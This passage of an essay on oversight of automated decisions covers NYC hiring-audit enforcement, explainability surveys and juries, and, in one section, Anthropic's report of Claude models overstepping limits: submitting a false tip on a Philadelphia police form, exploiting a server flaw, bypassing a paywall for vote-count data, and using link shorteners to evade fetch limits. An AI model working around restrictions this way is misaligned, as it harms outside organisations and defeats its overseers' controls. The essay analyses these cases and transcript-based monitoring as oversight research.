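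The Comptroller's audit of the department, published in December 2025, covered July 2023 to June 2025. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), his team looked at 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the department had found one. If all 17 were violations, the department's detection rate was about 6%, but some may not have been. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller found enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and reviewed compliance.

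The department could have learned this much earlier by having a second team recheck some of its compliance reviews, which is roughly what the Comptroller did. To find employers that hide their tools, it could ask randomly chosen employers which software they use to screen candidates. It could also test an employer's hiring process directly, whether or not the employer had posted an audit, by sending pairs of invented applications that differ only in the candidate's sex. A single pair would be weak evidence.

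The department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Illinois, by contrast, has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since 1 January 2026 and requires employers to give notice about AI (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Such a ban applies whether or not an employer publishes an audit, but enforcing it still requires data on how the employer's tool treats different groups.

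### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, falsely indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had assigned the model to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

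The police had the tip in their records but didn't know that an AI had sent it. The website's records listed it as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to investigators. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model submitted the form.

Two days later, the company published Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It describes four kinds of behaviour:

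- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on the model's tool for fetching web pages

Some cases involved websites of federal, state and local government agencies. In one incident, Claude obtained a token to query a dashboard of Georgia vote-count data that is normally sold. Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* that Claude did not access or change any voter registration records.

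Anthropic found the behaviour by reviewing records of what its models had done. This let it look for a pattern across cases that would have seemed unrelated one at a time, such as those involving the police form and a vote-count dashboard. Anthropic concluded that most of the cases were forms of "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. The company is changing its training to make this less likely, and it suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

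The delay was a serious weakness. By the time Anthropic warned the police, it was too late to prevent the false tip, and the spam label had done more to limit the harm than Anthropic's review. If the tip had reached a detective, they could have spent weeks on it before learning it was false. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal impact, but it withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is a good reason for secrecy, but it means outsiders can't check most of the claim.

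Reviewing past records can also miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an earlier search for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did in each run, and found three incidents. It missed a fourth, from January 2026, because the search had left out some transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff found the omitted transcripts in August while gathering records for METR.

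Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. People could not have done this review by hand, because it would take about 767,000 hours at five minutes per transcript. But the review relied on one Claude model to judge the behaviour of others, so it would help to know how many planted incidents that model could find.

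Random sampling would have worked well in Michigan but would have been almost useless here, because a random 3,000 of those 9.2 million transcripts would have had about a 0.03% chance of including any particular one. When a fault is this rare, reviewers need to search all the records for a warning sign, such as a form that a model submitted to an outside website.

A check before the action would have been even better. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automated check that blocks a model when it tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, ends the task and alerts a person. This check might not have stopped the false tip, because the model's job was to use real web pages. A rule against submitting forms on sites outside an approved list would have stopped it. Enforcing that rule would not require interpreting the model's reasoning,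 and it would interfere little with testing, since test tasks can use copies of websites.

### What the cases can and cannot establish

One documented case is enough to show that a failure is possible. After the Michigan case, nobody can reasonably assume that an agency would notice if nine in ten of its automatic findings were wrong. A case can also show how a failure happens. Cigna's doctors had the authority to reject a denial, so a regulator who checked only for that would have missed the problem.

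The cases are much weaker evidence about which remedy would have worked. The estimate that 30 files would have exposed MiDAS assumes that managers would have acted on the result. They might have ignored it, especially while the penalty fund was growing.

The cases also cannot show how common such failures are, because we know about them only because they went wrong and somebody found out. Suppose ten benefits agencies had failures as bad as Michigan's and all ten made the news. The failure rate would be 50% if 20 agencies used automated systems and 0.5% if 2,000 did, but the reports would look the same. They would also leave out any failure nobody had discovered.

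An incident rate can be hard to interpret even when the total number of transcripts is known. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, but most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the model had no opportunity to cause one. Among the 9.2 million transcripts that the first scan flagged, the rate was about one in 2.3 million, which still includes only incidents the search could detect.

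Successful oversight rarely produces a case report. If the lender's weekly sample revealed a faulty data import and staff fixed it quickly, the error would reach neither the press nor a court. To estimate how often oversight works, a regulator could choose lenders at random, investigate a random sample of each lender's refusals, and publish all the results, including those for lenders where it found nothing wrong.

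## Surveys and interviews on what people want explained

The people falsely accused in Michigan and the patients whose claims Cigna denied would probably have welcomed an explanation. How much accuracy people would give up to get one is less clear, but some researchers have asked them.

### Two citizens' juries

A citizens' jury is a group of ordinary people who hear evidence on a policy question, discuss it and vote. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two juries that met in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each had 18 members, roughly resembled the English population, and sat for five days. One expert witness argued for putting accuracy first and another for putting explanations first.

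The jurors chose between three hypothetical AI systems for each of four decisions. The partial explanation showed which inputs mattered but not how. The table shows the combined votes of both juries.

| Decision | Full explanation, 75% accurate | Partial explanation, 85% accurate | No explanation, 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Prioritising patients for a kidney transplant | 1 | 2 | 33 |
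| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation instead of court | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the medical cases, jurors mostly wanted a fast and correct answer. They thought patients could do little with the reasons for it, at least at first. A rejected job applicant could use feedback to improve, and an offender could learn what to work on. Jurors also worried more about biased data in hiring and criminal justice, and wanted people to be able to spot the bias. Many doubted that a job has a single best candidate, which makes a claim of 95% accuracy less impressive.

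Some jurors valued explanations but still chose the system that gave none. In the kidney case, 13 of the 36 thought it at least fairly important for a patient to receive an explanation, but 33 voted for the unexplained system.

One juror compared getting a kidney to winning the lottery, where you need to know that you won but not the order in which the balls were drawn. The comparison suits patients who get a kidney, but the system would also deny priority to patients with a higher risk of rejecting the organ, and they might want a reason as much as any job applicant would.

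The choice of witnesses may also have affected the votes. Jurors heard from a support worker at a stroke charity and a patient waiting for a kidney. On hiring and criminal justice, they heard from professionals who might use the systems, not from people the systems would assess.

A refused loan, which none of the scenarios covered, is more like a rejected job application than a stroke, because the nurse has time to read a letter and can correct her file. The lender's choice would also be easier than the jurors'. A ten-percentage-point fall in accuracy would mean 100,000 more wrong decisions a month, but adding a counterfactual explanation to an existing model doesn't change its accuracy.

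The ICO, the UK data protection regulator that helped commission the juries, acknowledges in *Project explAIn* (2019) that some experts consider the trade-off a false choice. It also reports that no juror wanted explanations in every context, and that only one wanted AI decisions explained where a person would not normally explain theirs.

The regulator then discussed the results with people from industry. Some agreed that AI should meet the same standard as human decision-makers. Others wanted a higher standard for AI, because people often give self-serving explanations that misrepresent how they decided. Some also said that organisations blame technical difficulty for missing explanations when the real obstacle is cost.

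### Rating an explanation and paying for it

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, ran seven studies with 2,475 people in total. In the first, participants rated how important it was for AI to be explainable, even if it was accurate, in each of 20 uses. On a scale from 1 to 5, the median was 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising pictures. Ratings did not differ significantly between AI that made the decision and AI that only advised a person.

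In later studies, people rated explanations of the same decision as more important when more was at stake and when the AI was allocating something in short supply, such as vaccines. The ratings fell only slightly as the AI's accuracy rose from 60% to 90%.

In two further studies, participants moved a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average they leaned towards accuracy, and slightly more so when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce. Those same conditions also made people value explanations more.

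Someone facing a serious decision can reasonably want both more accuracy and more explanation, so this is less contradictory than it sounds. The slider is also a poor guide to realistic choices. An AI that is "not at all accurate" is useless however good its explanations are, so a preference for accuracy on this scale doesn't show whether people would give up one percentage point of accuracy for an explanation.

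The jurors' votes also show that people don't always put accuracy first when the stakes are high. Although a criminal charge is serious, 28 of 36 jurors gave up some accuracy for at least a partial explanation. Their choices seem to have depended less on the stakes than on what the person could do with the reasons and how much the jurors trusted the data.

Surveys that don't mention trade-offs can easily exaggerate demand for explanations. Van der Veer and colleagues cite one in which 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, but nobody asked them how much accuracy they would give up for it.

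The juries and Nussberger and colleagues' experiments took place before the release of ChatGPT, so attitudes may have changed. A newer jury of 24 people met in Ireland from September to December 2024 to consider AI in health care. According to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025), it called for strong regulation and said that AI "should always work alongside humans". An explanation alone would not meet that demand for human involvement. The British jurors had also wanted doctors to deliver the kidney decisions and answer patients' questions, even if the AI gave no reasons.

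### Experts who want both

In 2025, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked 30 AI experts whether effective human oversight reduces the need for explainability. The Review's *AI Explainability* reports that 77%, or about 23, disagreed that it does.

Many of them argued that oversight depends on explanations. Sameer Gupta of DBS Bank said that without understanding how a system reaches its conclusions, a human reviewer becomes a rubber stamp. Others said explanations serve purposes that oversight doesn't. Bruno Bioni of Data Privacy Brasil pointed to due process, and Renato Leite Monteiro of the technology group e& pointed to people's ability to challenge decisions about them.

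Some panellists stressed the limits of explanation. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management called AI explainability "a fallacy", arguing that AI systems now rival the human brain in complexity. David Hardoon of Standard Chartered asked what needs explaining, to whom and why. Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute said that explanation is sometimes impossible, and that strong oversight and expertise in the field are then critical.

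Oversight without explanations is not always superficial. The Swedish radiologists did well without reasons from the AI, and they could check the image themselves. Gupta's warning applies better to a clerk who sees only a score and has no time to open the file.

The article recommends several measures that don't require any explanation of the model's reasoning. For example, it suggests comparing how often reviewers reject outputs in practice with how often they did in testing. If the lender's reviewers rejected 3% of decisions in testing and 0.2% six months later, a manager would have good reason to investigate.

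### What overseers say they do

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. The developers had access to far more information than they used. They rarely watched their agents work, and most never made a point of reading the agents' reasoning. Instead, they set limits beforehand, such as a list of things the agent must not delete. They also worked with the agent to plan tasks in small pieces, then reviewed the result. They may have seen little need to watch because small pieces finish quickly.

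When developers noticed trouble during a run, it was often because the agent was taking unusually long. One developer said that an agent was wrong about its own reasons roughly 10% of the time but still sounded confident. This makes it more understandable that developers ignore the reasoning, but checking how long a run takes won't reveal a mistake that an agent makes quickly.

The developers also found it difficult to review finished code. Code they had not written was hard to understand, and one developer spent a long time working out how to change a font size. After each correction, they felt they had to review everything again because the agent might have changed something else. Some didn't know how their agents reasoned or what happened to customer data.

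They coped by taking shortcuts. Some trusted that the agent had followed its plan and also treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, although the hidden mistakes in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment had passed such tests.

The developers were more careful with work they would have to answer for. One read and approved every line of code in serious projects, because colleagues would rely on that developer to know exactly how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. This is a sensible way to divide attention as long as the prototypes are not later put to serious use.

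Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and all 17 used agents regularly. Interviews also depend on what people remember and are willing to admit, so the developers' actual reviews may have been less thorough than they described.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) observed four workshops in which people new to the job oversaw an AI that graded student tests. The participants worked in groups of three and had backgrounds in psychology or computer science. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating.

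The reviewers preferred to look for errors where they knew the AI was weak, or to make sure borderline cases got a fair grade. Some focused on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. That may keep them motivated, but it is a bad way to choose a sample because the hard tests may contain more errors.

The participants wanted a clear role, insight into the AI's abilities and decisions, a meaningful contribution, and contact with other overseers. Only the wish for insight into the AI is a request for explanation, so a lender could give its reviewers excellent explanations and still leave them bored, isolated and unsure which errors to look for.

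### Wanting an explanation and using it

People who ask for an explanation do not always look at it. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* describes a December 2025 working paper by the economist Alex Chan. Participants acted as loan officers and had to give a real, interest-free $10,000 loan to one of two unemployed borrowers. About 80% chose to see the AI's risk ratings, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when they could.

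Participants who earned more if the loan was repaid were more likely to want the rating, but also more likely to avoid the explanation, especially when they knew it might involve race or gender. When Chan replaced the demographic information with arbitrary details, this difference almost disappeared. The participants seem to have been avoiding evidence of discrimination that might have made the profitable choice uncomfortable. If a lender rewards its staff only for repayment, they could therefore leave explanations of biased decisions unopened.

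A second experiment suggests that people also misjudge when an explanation would help. Participants saw a borrower whom the AI had rated high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. They said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. Then they found out for free that the borrower had spent those years earning a professional certificate.

This should have made the explanation more valuable, because it could show whether the gap caused the rating. If it did, the AI had probably misread a harmless fact; otherwise, the rating might still be right. But the amount participants would pay for it fell by 25.6%. The amount rose (by 23.7%) only when the researchers guided them through this reasoning.

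This also helps explain why the earlier experiments found so little benefit from many explanations. A reason is most useful to someone who has information the model lacks, and most participants in those experiments had none. The nurse has such information, so the words "existing debt" would mean more to her than to a clerk.

Reviewers' preferences are a poor guide, so the lender would learn more by recording which reviewers open the explanations and whether those reviewers find more of the planted errors.

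### Whether people are owed reasons

Some of the demand for explanations is unrelated to accuracy. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) describes a debate between philosophers who judge a procedure by its results and those who think people are owed reasons whatever the results.

The first view resembles a common defence of criminal trials, that they are just if they convict the guilty and free the innocent often enough. Durán and Jongsma argue that a doctor can likewise trust a dose from a reliable AI system without knowing how the system calculated it. Krishnan adds that people can detect discrimination from the pattern of outcomes, without explaining individual decisions. On this view, reasons that don't improve results are a courtesy, and people shouldn't have to accept worse decisions to get them.

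Most people would object to a court that refused to hear the accused, even if its verdicts were just as accurate. Meyerson and Mackenzie hold that defendants should be able to present evidence even when the court doesn't need it to reach the right result. Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on "informed self-advocacy", the ability to plan around the rules and to challenge mistakes. Lazar focuses on power and holds that those who have it must exercise it legitimately, even when they use it well.

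These arguments from respect are persuasive when giving reasons only costs money, but weaker when it makes decisions less accurate, because the additional people who get wrong decisions deserve respect too. If an opaque model wrongly refuses 5,000 applicants a month and a readable one wrongly refuses 6,000, a lender using the readable model would have to tell the additional 1,000 that it refused them so that everyone could have an explanation.

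The ability to contest decisions partly answers this, since some of the 6,000 could use the reasons they were given to get their refusals reversed. If nobody could successfully challenge the opaque model, the readable one would leave fewer people wrongly refused if more than one in six of its wrongful refusals were reversed. That rate would be hard to reach, given how rarely American patients appeal their insurers' denials, though vague explanations may be one reason so few do.

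Access to the data would be enough for some challenges, such as the nurse's. But if the system marked her down for working nights, every fact in the file could be correct, and she could object only if she knew the reason. Buijsman makes this point about disputes over reasoning in general. He also considers publishing a system's goals, error rates and biases instead, which would help people oppose the system as a whole but not challenge a single decision.

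Trust is the weakest of the three reasons. An explanation can make people trust a bad system as readily as a good one, so greater trust helps only if the system deserves it. Giving the nurse a false rationale would be worse than giving her none, because it would disrespect her and misdirect her appeal.

Buijsman concludes that the decision needs explaining, not the AI. He would let opaque systems support people who can give their own reasons, but avoid systems that in effect make the decision and leave a person to check it. If the lender took this approach with every application, people would again have to decide a million cases by hand. The lender could instead use it for appeals, where a person would decide the case afresh and give the nurse the reasons that actually determined the new decision.
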